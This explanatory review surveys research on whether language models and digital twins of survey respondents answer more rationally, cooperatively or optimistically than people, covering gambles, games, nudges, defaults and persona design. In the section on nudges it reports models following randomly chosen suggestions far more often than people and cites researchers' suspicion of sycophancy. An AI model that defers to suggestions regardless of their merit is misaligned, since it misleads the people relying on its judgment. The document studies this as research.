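### Facts, beliefs and preferences

Some of the earliest simulations of this kind produced too many correct answers. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) recount the history in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai, in work first released in 2022, ran classic experiments on GPT models. One early model, text-davinci-002, behaved much like people in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In a disguised version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, it obeyed 75% of the time, compared with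 65% in the original.

More advanced models, including GPT-4, did worse at imitating people on a simpler task, estimating general-knowledge quantities. People's estimates scatter around the truth and their errors partly cancel, so a crowd's average can be more accurate than most of its members' estimates. The simulated crowds often gave the exact answer instead. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai called this "hyper-accuracy distortion". Toubia and colleagues' digital twins showed the same effect on the question about African countries.

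In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models' beliefs and preferences separately. They put sixteen questions from the psychology literature to twelve models, 100 times each. Ten questions concern beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, and six concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (repeating the most common human error), or neither. The table shows how many questions each of the four large models answered in each of these ways more than half the time.

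| Model | Preference questions answered with the human error (of 6) | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

One of the preference questions gives the respondent $1,000, then offers a further $500 for sure or a 50% chance of a further $1,000. A second scenario gives the respondent $2,000, then offers a sure loss of $500 or a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer the same choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Under expected utility theory, a cautious person takes the certain sum in both. Most people take it when the choice is framed as a gain but gamble when it is framed as a loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made this human error in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B never made it.

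Larger and newer models gave more rational answers about beliefs but less rational ones about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. On preferences, Claude 2 made the human error on one of six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. The comparison by size is rough because GPT-4o is counted as the smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either model and GPT-4o scores slightly higher on a standard test of knowledge.

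Differences in the tasks could explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o choose gambles almost exactly by expected value. In the $1,500 question, the certain sum and the gamble have the same expected value, so a respondent that maximises expected value has no reason to prefer either. Bini and colleagues' reply format also put the choice before the explanation, so the model could not write out a calculation first, and Liu and colleagues found that answers without reasoning were much less rational.

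Leakage is another possible explanation, since all sixteen questions come from published work and several are famous. Textbooks teach the correct answer to a question about coin tosses but present a dislike of losses as normal human behaviour, so a model that had absorbed them might well give rational answers about beliefs and human ones about preferences. Bini and colleagues instead suspect that training on human feedback gives models human preferences, and that more data and computing power help models find the statistically correct belief. They did not test either idea.

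Their two other experiments used new material, which reduces the risk of leakage. In one, six models forecast a series of numbers from a chart. Each number equalled some fraction of the previous one plus a random shock. When the fraction is zero, a high number doesn't help predict the next one, but people still tend to expect another high one. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash did the same. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the correct forecast for the next number, but even their beliefs were not reliably rational. They made the same error as people when forecasting five steps ahead, and again when the prompt gave them the formula behind the series, although knowing the formula had made no difference to people in the original study.

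In the other experiment, models saw the price charts of 1,000 real stocks and were asked how much of an endowment to invest. People's investments depend partly on which daily returns stand out visually. This effect was stronger in the larger Claude and Gemini models than in the smaller ones, while the evidence for the GPT models was weaker. This agrees with the results on preferences.

Bini and colleagues also added an instruction to the prompt to answer as "a real-world retail investor". This lowered the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only 3.9 percentage points and had no clear effect on beliefs. They also tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, followed by a warning to avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions about risk, this lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points and raised the share of human-like ones by about 20, perhaps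 because the model imitated the summary instead of following the warning.

### Games against another player

In a game, the best choice depends on what the other players do. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

The 11–20 money request game measures how far ahead a player thinks. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives an extra 20. The obvious starting point is 20, but 19 is the best reply to 20, 18 is the best reply to 19, and so on. Because an opponent who foresees a choice can undercut it, players in equilibrium choose at random, asking for 15, 16 or 17 about 70% of the time. In the original experiment, by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, about three-quarters of people asked for 17, 18 or 19, stopping after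 a few steps of reasoning, as bounded rationality would suggest.

Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, tested eight language models on the game. Nearly all the methods they tried, including advanced ones, failed to reproduce the human distribution of requests. The failures had no single cause and varied with the language of the prompt, the role assigned to the model and its safeguards. They call the responses "inconsistent and idiosyncratic". These errors differ from hyper-rationality because they change direction with the prompt, so correcting for a consistent bias cannot fix them.

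Much of the other work uses the prisoner's dilemma. In one common version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Many people cooperate anyway. A simulated respondent that defects more often than people do is hyper-rational in the self-interested sense, while one that cooperates more often may be more trusting.

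Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that models can depart from human behavior toward either rational play or optimism. Their human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who played one-off games drawn from 121 variants. The variants differed in whether cooperating was the better choice for a self-interested player. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in roughly the same variants as people did, while Qwen 2.5 7B followed the Nash equilibrium closely. Mistral 7B cooperated in 72% of cases, compared with 48% for people. It behaved like the optimists, the original researchers' name for the one-fifth of the human players who cooperate whenever that could lead to the best possible outcome and trust the other player to do the same.

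Llama cooperated 40% of the time, eight percentage points below the human rate, and Qwen cooperated 57% of the time, nine points above it. The two averages are about equally close to the human rate, and only the pattern across the 121 variants shows that Llama behaved more like people while Qwen behaved more as the theory predicts.

Llama's resemblance to people also depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked for only a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern emerged after they guided the model through several steps of reasoning and used a second model to discard illogical replies. Reasoning moved Llama towards human behaviour here but moved models towards expected value in Liu and colleagues' gambles, so its effect is not always the same. Some of the close fit may come from the researchers refining their method by trial. They have registered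 predictions for games that nobody has yet played, which would be a fairer test.

The results are less encouraging when the game is repeated. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models, including the same versions of Llama and Qwen, over 100 rounds. All five differed from the human cooperation rate, including the Llama model that had matched people in one-off games, and most cooperated too much. When players changed opponents between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models exceeded 80%. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that the older models Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were also more inclined to cooperate than people, mainly because they cooperated at first with an opponent whom most people would have distrusted from the start.

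The newest and largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation depended heavily on the model, ranging from 1.5% of prisoner's dilemma choices (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off versions. That is only a rough benchmark, because the models played ten rounds, and repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate early on. Still, the two extremes are too far apart for both to match any single human rate.

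The final round is a cleaner test because nobody can punish a defector afterwards. About 10 to 20% of people still cooperate in the final round. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so about 57% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro never did. Until then, Gemini 3 Pro had cooperated more than half the time, and more often than people for most of the game. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round.

The cooperation rate can also change sharply when a developer updates its models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. The models behaved much more alike in competitive games, where they came close to the theoretical answer. For example, they bid their true valuation in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large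 Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) also reports substantial differences among seven leading models, across more than 200,000 decisions.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies, describes the direction of the differences between models and people as "strikingly consistent", with models fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect, so a model that cooperates more than people and one that cooperates less would both fit that description. At least two of the studies in the review's table also had no human participants to compare with. A more modest reading is that models often differ from people in games, in ways that depend on the game and the model.

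In most of these experiments, the model played as itself, without a persona. The results show the default behaviour that a persona has to change, and a more detailed persona may change more of it.

### Nudges

A nudge changes how options are presented without changing the options themselves, for example by marking one as the default. A rational respondent would take a nudge into account only if it carried useful information. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) found that models mostly responded to nudges more than people do, which is the opposite of hyper-rational behavior.

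Researchers adapted a game in which players choose among baskets of hidden prizes and can spend points to look inside. Eight models played, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini. When one basket became the default, the share of people who chose it rose from 51% to 88%. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it 89 to 91% of the time, close to the human rate, but Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined it at first and often chose it later.

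However, the default was the basket with the most prizes in total, so accepting it was usually a good choice. The models that always accepted it earned 179.5 points on average, compared with 174.9 for people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. How often a respondent follows a nudge is therefore a poor measure of irrationality by itself.

Suggestions provide clearer evidence. At the start of some rounds, a message recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed the largest quantity of any prize in it. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. GPT-4o earned 171.4 points without suggestions, about the same as people, but less than 159 with them, while people's earnings hardly changed.

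When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini were exceptions, accepting it 13% and 15% of the time, compared with 34% for people. Adding examples of real human play to the prompt made some models gather information more like people do, but did not eliminate their sensitivity to nudges. Cherep and colleagues suspect sycophancy is the cause but did not test for it.

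In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) conclude from the literature that models' behavior ranges from human bias to economic rationality. The suggestion results fall outside that range, since the models were further from the rational choice than people were. Averaging a simulated respondent's answers with a perfectly rational respondent's would reduce this error but increase the error in step-by-step gambles.

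### Where the label fits

The term "hyper-rational" fits models best on tasks whose answer they can look up or calculate, provided the models are large enough or reason before answering. Hyper-rationality isn't a general trait. Models that reason through gambles can still follow a bad suggestion, and one generation of a company's models can defect almost always while another cooperates half the time.

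In these studies, researchers gave most of the gambles, belief questions and nudges to models released between 2022 and early 2025. Many newer models reason by default before answering, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this would strengthen the models' tendency to choose by expected value. Researchers who want an intuitive answer might have to turn the reasoning off. Cooperation is harder to predict because no trend holds across developers. Switching a simulation of public-spirited behaviour from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini could produce a collapse in cooperation that reflects only the change of model.

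## Matched comparisons of people and their digital twins

A persona that contains hundreds of a real person's answers, including their mistakes, should move a model further from the default behaviour seen in the choice tasks and games. The largest test of this so far is a mega-study by Peng, Gui and colleagues, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, first released under a different title in 2025 and published in *Science Advances* in 2026.

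### The design of the Columbia mega-study

For the project, 23 researchers, most of them at Columbia University, designed 19 sub-studies on subjects including hidden fees, organ donation, luxury sweaters and online privacy. Before collecting data, they registered 164 outcomes to compare, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Between April and June 2025 they recruited 1,784 participants from the panel that Toubia and colleagues had built. Each person took part in an average of seven or eight sub-studies.

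The twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and each persona contained one person's answers to the panel's more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Of these questions, 85 tested cognitive ability and 48 came from experiments on classic errors of judgment, so the model's input included the person's own answers to problems that many people get wrong. The prompt also included an instruction to respond while "accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

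Both features should have made the twins less rational, so any hyper-rationality in the results remained despite them. The researchers did not run the twins without the instruction, so they could not measure how much it helped.

Each twin answered the same survey as the person it simulated. If the person had been randomly assigned one of several versions of a question, the twin received the same version. A few sub-studies showed people pictures and gave the twins written descriptions instead.

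### Accuracy, correlation and spread

The researchers compared the full twins with two simpler simulations and with random answers.

| Information about the person in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

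The twins' accuracy was 0.119 higher than random answering. A model given no information about the person achieved 88% of this gain, and a model given 14 demographic facts achieved 98%. The difference between the demographic personas and the full personas was small enough to be due to chance.

The rise in correlation shows that the longer personas helped more with telling people apart. Even with no personal information in the prompt, the correlation was 0.080, because participants often saw different versions of a question and a generic answer can reflect those differences. Correlations tended to be higher for questions about cognitive skills and technology, and lower where one answer was more socially desirable than the others.

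A correlation of 0.20 is weak, but 500 old answers can't fully predict a person's response to a new question. To estimate the limit, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on the same personas and some participants' real answers to each new question. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given none of those answers, matched the correlation of the program trained on about 180 people, but their accuracy only matched that of the program trained on about 75.

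The twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers varied less than people's on 154. In an experiment on advertising, people and their twins rated how fair it was for a company to advertise a snack either to women only or to everyone. The twins' average ratings were close to people's, and both groups rated targeting women as less fair. But the twins' ratings varied less, with 63% of them giving a 7 out of 9, compared with 20% of people.

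This narrow spread suggests how a rational or optimistic lean could survive a long persona. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no persona, and by 0.252 from its own person's answer. Some of the larger gap is unavoidable, since human answers contain random variation that no simulation could predict. Still, the persona moved the model only part of the way toward the person's answer. If the model's default answer is the correct one, or the trusting one, much of that default will remain in the twin. Peng and colleagues think the twins probably become hyper-rational in this way, but they have not tested it.

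The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates. The researchers suspect that the training text represents these groups better. Hyper-rationality could also contribute, because a twin that gives correct answers will match a well-informed person more often than a poorly informed one.

### Knowledge and quantitative judgment

The clearest evidence that digital twins know more than the people they simulate comes from a sub-study of hidden fees, such as the "resort fee" on a hotel bill or the "concession recovery fee" on a rental car. Each of 400 people saw six fees from a set of 19 and tried to pick the correct definition of each from four options. People chose correctly 51.75% of the time, and their twins 99.88%.

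In the same sub-study, this knowledge did not shift the twins' opinions in a consistent direction. After each definition question, the survey told people the correct answer and asked how fair the fee was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.28 for people and 3.27 for twins, but ratings of seven individual fees differed by a statistically significant amount. The twins judged three of these fees to be fairer than people did and four to be less fair. For example, people rated a delivery fee for tickets at 2.56 and twins rated it at 3.61, while people rated a toll transponder fee on a rental car at 4.15 and twins rated it at 3.27.

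The twins supported government regulation of pricing more than people did, by an average of 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. Ignorance of the fees is unlikely to explain the difference, because people had just learned the correct definitions. The difference also depended on ideology. For each step to the right on a five-point scale, support fell by 0.44 points among people and by 0.97 among twins. By these estimates, twins of people well to the right of the panel's average supported regulation less than those people did. A forecast based on the twins would overstate the public's support for regulation, and it would overstate the political divide even more. Stereotyping therefore explains part of the result without any need for hyper-rationality or optimism.

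Another sub-study tested what its designers call quantitative intuition, the skill of combining numbers with judgment. The 1,323 participants first rated 38 statements about their own habits of thought. On the half about quantitative thinking, people averaged 3.579 and their twins 3.573. Participants then did two practical tasks. In one, they had a few pieces of information about a problem and could choose to work out a rough estimate. In the other, they used data to explain a struggling company's situation, and the designers preferred answers that drew the facts together over answers that only repeated them.

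| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to make a rough estimate | 59.4% | 99.9% |
| Drew the company's facts together | 71.5% | 99.8% |

The twins' questionnaire answers described ordinary thinkers, but the twins performed almost perfectly on the tasks. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have seen no problem on the quantitative scale. The personas included the low scores that people had earned on earlier tests, but these did not carry over to the tasks.

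These two tasks are weaker evidence of rationality than the fee definitions, because they have a preferred answer rather than a correct one. Someone who declines to guess may be cautious, and someone paid per survey may summarise the data because it takes less effort. A language model has no such reason to save effort. The scoring of the company task is also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o mini classified the answers and might favour the style of another OpenAI model. A research assistant agreed with it on all 20 answers they both scored, but that is a small check for such a bias. Leakage is not a concern here, because the researchers developed the scale alongside the study.

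### Decoys

Suppose a shop sells a cheap printer and a better, more expensive one, then adds a third that costs as much as the better one but is worse. Nobody has a reason to buy the third printer, so a consistent shopper would ignore it. In many experiments, however, such a decoy makes the better printer more popular, which researchers call the attraction effect. In the related compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new alternative makes it the middle choice.

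In the mega-study, 501 people and their twins chose between printers, televisions and phone plans that the researchers had invented. The decoy made people more likely to choose the target, the option it was meant to favour. Its estimated effect on the twins was slightly negative but not reliably different from zero, as one would expect if the twins were hyper-rational.

But the twins chose the target far more often than people did to begin with. In the researchers' statistical model, their odds of choosing it were about 17 times as high, which left less room for a decoy to raise the figure. This suggests that the twins may simply have preferred quality to price so strongly that they would ignore the decoy whether or not they were rational in other ways. A better test would use products that the twins found about equally attractive.

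The compromise effect is even weaker evidence. Peng and colleagues list the twins' failure to show it among the signs of hyper-rationality, but the human participants as a whole did not show it either. The effect appeared only among people who took longer over their choices, so carelessness is unlikely to have caused it.

### Defaults

In the sub-study on defaults, 600 people made two decisions. The first was about organ donation and used the wording of the original experiment. A random half read that they were not donors unless they signed up, and the other half read that they were donors unless they opted out. The second decision was between a cheaper electricity supplier and a green one, with one or the other set as the default. The table shows the estimated strength of the default effect in log-odds, where 0 means no effect.

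| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, original wording | 0.09 (p = 0.28) | 0.92 (p < 0.001) |
| Green energy, altered wording | 0.50 (p < 0.001) | 0.14 (p = 0.08) |

When donation was the default, 88% of twins and 61% of people remained donors. Across both versions, the rates were 71% and 59%. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 54% of twins and 57% of people signed up when donation was not the default. Making donation the default therefore raised the donation rate by about 34 percentage points among twins and about four among people.

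In the green energy task, the default had no reliably detectable effect on the twins, though it may have had a small one. The effect was clearly weaker than it was on people. Yet the twins predicted individual choices better in this task, matching their human counterparts 69% of the time, compared with 58% for organ donation. Accurately predicting who will choose green energy evidently doesn't guarantee accurately predicting how a default will change those choices.

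### Leakage or hyper-rationality

Peng and colleagues attribute the organ donation result to leakage. Hyper-rationality alone would predict weak default effects in both tasks. Leakage doesn't easily explain the green energy result by itself, because that task also comes from a published experiment, with little changed except the company names. Both results would make sense if the model recognised only the famous organ donation experiment and otherwise ignored defaults.

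The leakage explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. It also rests on two tasks that differ in more than how well known they are, since one is a moral decision about the body and the other involves a monthly bill. Social desirability could also play a part, because donating organs is admirable, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the twins were no more willing than people to sign up when donation was not the default. A stronger test would keep the structure of the organ donation question and disguise its subject. If leakage is the cause, the twins' default effect should shrink.

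The sub-study on reminders to think about accuracy before sharing news supports the leakage explanation, because the twins again showed a published effect that people did not. In both cases, leakage would have hidden hyper-rationality rather than created it. Leakage also cannot explain the twins' knowledge of fees, because twins that reproduced what studies report about consumers would have been confused by fees, as consumers are.

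Like the pro-human and pro-technology patterns, hyper-rationality and the paper's other distortions came from exploratory analysis, and the researchers had not registered a prediction about which way the twins would differ from people. This hardly matters for the result on fees, because no reasonable choice of analysis would close a gap between 52% and nearly 100%. It matters more for the claim that a single tendency explains the results on knowledge, decoys and defaults.

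Two further sub-studies show that whether the twins seem hyper-rational depends on which results one counts. In one, participants wrote about a time when they felt grateful or lacked control. This changed the twins' ratings of those feelings more than people's, which does not suggest a detached reasoner. In the other, the researchers wondered whether the obedience that models learn in training would make twins easy to sway, but being asked to consider the opposing side of an issue affected the twins less than it affected people. The twins were more suggestible than people in one setting and less in the other, so "hyper-rational" does not describe how they respond to influence in general.

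### Tests with newer models

Peng and colleagues repeated the mega-study with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1. None did significantly better than GPT-4.1, and neither did Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments. Setting GPT-4.1's temperature to 0 improved its results slightly, to an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

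These tests compared overall closeness and spread. They did not single out the questions about rationality, and a newer model could make more humanlike errors without becoming more accurate overall. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It examines construct validity, or whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. For example, a digital twin might give plausible answers to personality questions, but those answers might not relate to one another as a person's do.

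In one of their studies, Zhang and Ma used six models to build digital twins of Toubia and colleagues' panel, then ran 16 classic judgment experiments on the twins. They counted an effect as reproduced only if it matched the panel's own results, not those in the original publications. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced five of the 16 effects. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reproduced six each, two versions of DeepSeek V3 reproduced seven each, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

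The twins avoided many of people's errors because they knew or calculated the best answer, as did the twins that Toubia and colleagues built on an earlier model. On the question about African countries, three of the models gave the correct number at least 92% of the time. All six always made the best guess when predicting a coloured light. In the problem where a vaccine kills fewer people than the disease it prevents, five models refused the vaccine between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, while people refused it about 45% of the time.

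In other cases, the twins did not make the human error but were still not rational. People who have already paid for something are often reluctant to give it up, although money that is gone should not affect the decision. In five of the six models, this sunk-cost effect was reversed, which is also an error because a rational respondent would show no effect.

In another problem, the task is to read a description of a man drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers and estimate how likely he is to be an engineer. People tend to rely on the description and neglect the make-up of the group. Three of the models often ignored the description and gave the group's percentage of engineers, which is correct only if the description contains no useful information. Counting the human errors that a model avoids therefore exaggerates how rational it is.

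Zhang and Ma's results also complicate the leakage account. The 16 experiments are classics, so if fame were enough to make twins copy human errors, the twins should have reproduced most of them, but five of the six models reproduced fewer than half. One possible reason, which could also account for Bini and colleagues' results, is that many of these problems have a right answer for a model to learn. Organ donation has none, so the model can only recall what people did. This explanation does not fit the finding that none of the DeepSeek models changed its attitude to risk when a choice was framed as a loss instead of a gain, although people's tendency to do so is among the best-known findings in the field.

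Newer models were not consistently better at reproducing human errors. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 effects, but Gemma 4, which is also recent, reproduced the fewest. Toubia and colleagues' data have been public since 2025, so the training data of later models may include the panel's answers. V4-Flash was slightly less accurate than the older DeepSeek models at matching individual answers, so reproducing the average error did not help it identify which people make the error.

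### When a persona helps

Zhang and Ma also varied the content of the personas and had the twins answer personality questionnaires. Personas containing only the most relevant earlier answers worked nearly as well as complete ones, and both worked much better than demographic facts alone. A similar pattern appears in the mega-study's sub-study on quantitative intuition, where twins' descriptions of their own thinking correlated with people's at about 0.5. For questions about how people's employers think, the correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.25, because the personas contained nothing about workplaces. A long persona is therefore most useful when it includes questions like the new one. On an unfamiliar subject, the twin relies more on the model's own knowledge and views.

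Adding context about the time of the survey to the twins' prompts made little difference to their accuracy. Zhang and Ma used a survey that followed the same people through the Covid-19 pandemic, and added the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whichever was added. The models could usually identify the dates and events when asked, so overlooking the information doesn't fully explain the result. This is discouraging for using twins to track changes in public opinion, although accuracy could stay the same while some answers shift.

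### Whether experts can predict the errors

A biased simulation would still be useful if experienced users knew how to correct it. Peng and colleagues tested whether they do by surveying people they recruited through LinkedIn and a mailing list for decision-making researchers. After exclusions, 68 remained, including 27 academics, 15 managers and 20 students. They read descriptions of five of the experiments, including the one on the green energy default. For each experiment, they saw how people and twins had answered in the control condition, then predicted how both groups would answer in the treatment condition.

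The respondents predicted effects on people more accurately than effects on twins. The real effect on people fell within the margin of error of the respondents' average prediction in all five experiments, but the effect on twins fell outside it in three. Relative to the true value, the respondents' error was about seven percentage points larger for twins than for people.

The respondents had no practice with these twins, and nearly a third were students, so specialists might do better after seeing more results. But the twins' errors in the mega-study do not follow an easily learned rule. Someone who had learned from the green energy task that twins underreact to defaults would have corrected the organ donation result in the wrong direction. For now, researchers have to put a new question to some people to find out how the twins' answers differ from theirs.

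## Optimism in surveys and in simulated groups

The mega-study's evidence that digital twins think well of others comes mainly from two of its 19 sub-studies. In sub-study 15, Peng and colleagues found that twins were more likely than the people they simulate to believe that others are fair and can be trusted. They also agreed more that people should take care of themselves and were more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. In sub-study 16, the twins took a relatively more favourable view of people who donate to both political parties.

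Peng and colleagues call these views "pro-human" and also apply the label to the twins' stronger support for regulating hidden fees. The answers about trust and fairness fit the label well because they express a belief about how other people behave, but the other answers are harder to interpret.

### What "pro-human" covers

Someone may agree that people should take care of themselves out of confidence in them, or out of unwillingness to help them. Surveys often present this view as the alternative to government help, and in the United States it appeals mostly to conservatives. The twins leaned towards both self-reliance and paying more tax for healthcare, an unusual combination in American politics.

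The two answers are logically compatible, since a person can expect adults to support themselves and still want the state to treat the sick. It may also be that few twins held both views. The twins exaggerated the ideological divide over fee regulation, and if they did the same here, both averages could have risen without any twin holding both views. This invented example uses a scale from 1 to 5 and a population split evenly between conservatives and liberals.

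| | Conservatives | Liberals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance, people | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Self-reliance, twins | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Taxes for healthcare, people | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Taxes for healthcare, twins | 2.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Each group of twins is an exaggerated version of the people it represents, but the twins as a whole score higher than people do on both questions. A tendency to agree would also raise both scores if the questions were statements to agree or disagree with.

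The result about donors is ambiguous too. Many people would suspect someone who gives to both parties of buying influence. A language model trained to be even-handed about politics might treat the same donor as balanced, and that answer would reflect that training more than optimism about people.

A result from sub-study 10 also contradicts the label. When the twins rated ideas for creativity, they gave human ideas lower ratings because they came from humans. The table compares all these results with three possible explanations, though some of the entries are debatable.

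| How the twins differed from people | Optimism about people | Social desirability | Left-leaning politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| More belief that people are fair and trustworthy | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| More agreement that people should take care of themselves | Unclear | Unclear | Doesn't fit |
| More willingness to pay taxes for healthcare | Unclear | Fits | Fits |
| More favourable view of donors to both parties | Unclear | Fits | Unclear |
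| More support for regulating fees | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Fits |
| Lower creativity ratings for human ideas | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Unclear |

Support for regulation suggests distrust of sellers, so it counts against optimism about people. Optimism clearly explains only the first row, and trust and fairness are similar enough to count as one topic. The evidence supports the claim that the twins trusted people more than real people do, but "pro-human" is too broad a description.

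### Personas written by a model

A digital twin's persona comes from a real person, which limits how far the model can idealise it. Many simulations have no data on real people, so researchers ask the model to invent the personas too. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of each persona the model wrote, from a few facts to a full description of a life. As the model wrote more, the personas became more positive and the simulated opinions shifted, favouring the Democrats in simulated American presidential elections. The source of the detail therefore matters as well as the amount, because a person's own survey answers help a model tell that person from others, while invented details add more of the model's own bias.

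Models also tend to give invented people prestigious jobs. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models each write at least 1,100 social roles, then compared the occupations with estimates for the world's workforce. They also counted how often books mention jobs of each type.

| Type of job | Share of the world's workers | Share of model-written roles | Share of job mentions in books |
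|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2%, depending on the model | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | Up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farming, forestry, fishing and elementary work such as cleaning | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

Bian and colleagues conclude that the imbalance comes from the models' training text. That is probably part of the explanation, but the share of professionals differed more than twofold between models that must have learned from much of the same text. The imbalance also looks larger against the global benchmark than it would against the population of a rich country, where few people farm.

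An unrepresentative set of jobs can make a simulated public look optimistic even if the model plays every individual perfectly. In surveys, people with more education tend to be more trusting. Suppose half of graduates and a quarter of everyone else say that most people can be trusted. If graduates make up 35% of the population, the overall figure is about 34%. If a model creates so many professionals that 70% of the simulated population are graduates, the figure rises to 42.5%. Researchers can avoid this error by taking the occupations from census data.

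### Conversations without conflict

Bian and colleagues then placed simulated people in chatrooms, where they took turns writing messages that suited their roles. To reduce the effect of the idealised jobs, the researchers gave some of the simulated people personas written by humans. The topics came from the models, a collection of human chats and a list of debate questions. The eight models were GPT-4o, o3 and the older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from OpenAI, three of Meta's Llama models, and DeepSeek's Chat and Reasoner. o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply.

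The human benchmark was about 19,500 online conversations between pairs of people whom researchers had paid to chat. In one of its two collections, each person played a character described in five sentences. In the other, the pairs discussed articles and facts they had just read.

Consecutive messages were more alike in the simulated chats than in the human ones. The researchers measured this by converting each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculating how close the lists were. The simulated messages also became more alike over the first 30 turns, and topics that came up early lasted longer. After one agent mentioned a park, the others kept bringing up the park and the picnics they might have there instead of suggesting somewhere else.

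Similarity was highest on the debate questions, where one might expect the most disagreement. The agents may still have disagreed, because two people arguing about school uniforms will both keep talking about uniforms. The measure is a more reliable sign of how narrow a conversation is than of how much the speakers agree.

The researchers measured tone with VADER, a program that gives each emotional word a positive or negative score and adds up the scores. It converts the total, x, to a number between −1 and 1 with the formula x ÷ √(x² + 15). Seven of the eight models wrote more positive messages than people did in either of the two human collections. The eighth, o3, wrote more positive messages than those in one collection but did not differ significantly from the other. DeepSeek-Reasoner was also less positive than the models without built-in reasoning.

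The formula starts from a total, so a long message can score higher than a short one without being more cheerful. A message with one word worth +2 scores 0.46, while one twice as long with two such words scores 0.72. If the models wrote longer messages than people did, as chat models often do, length accounts for part of the difference in tone.

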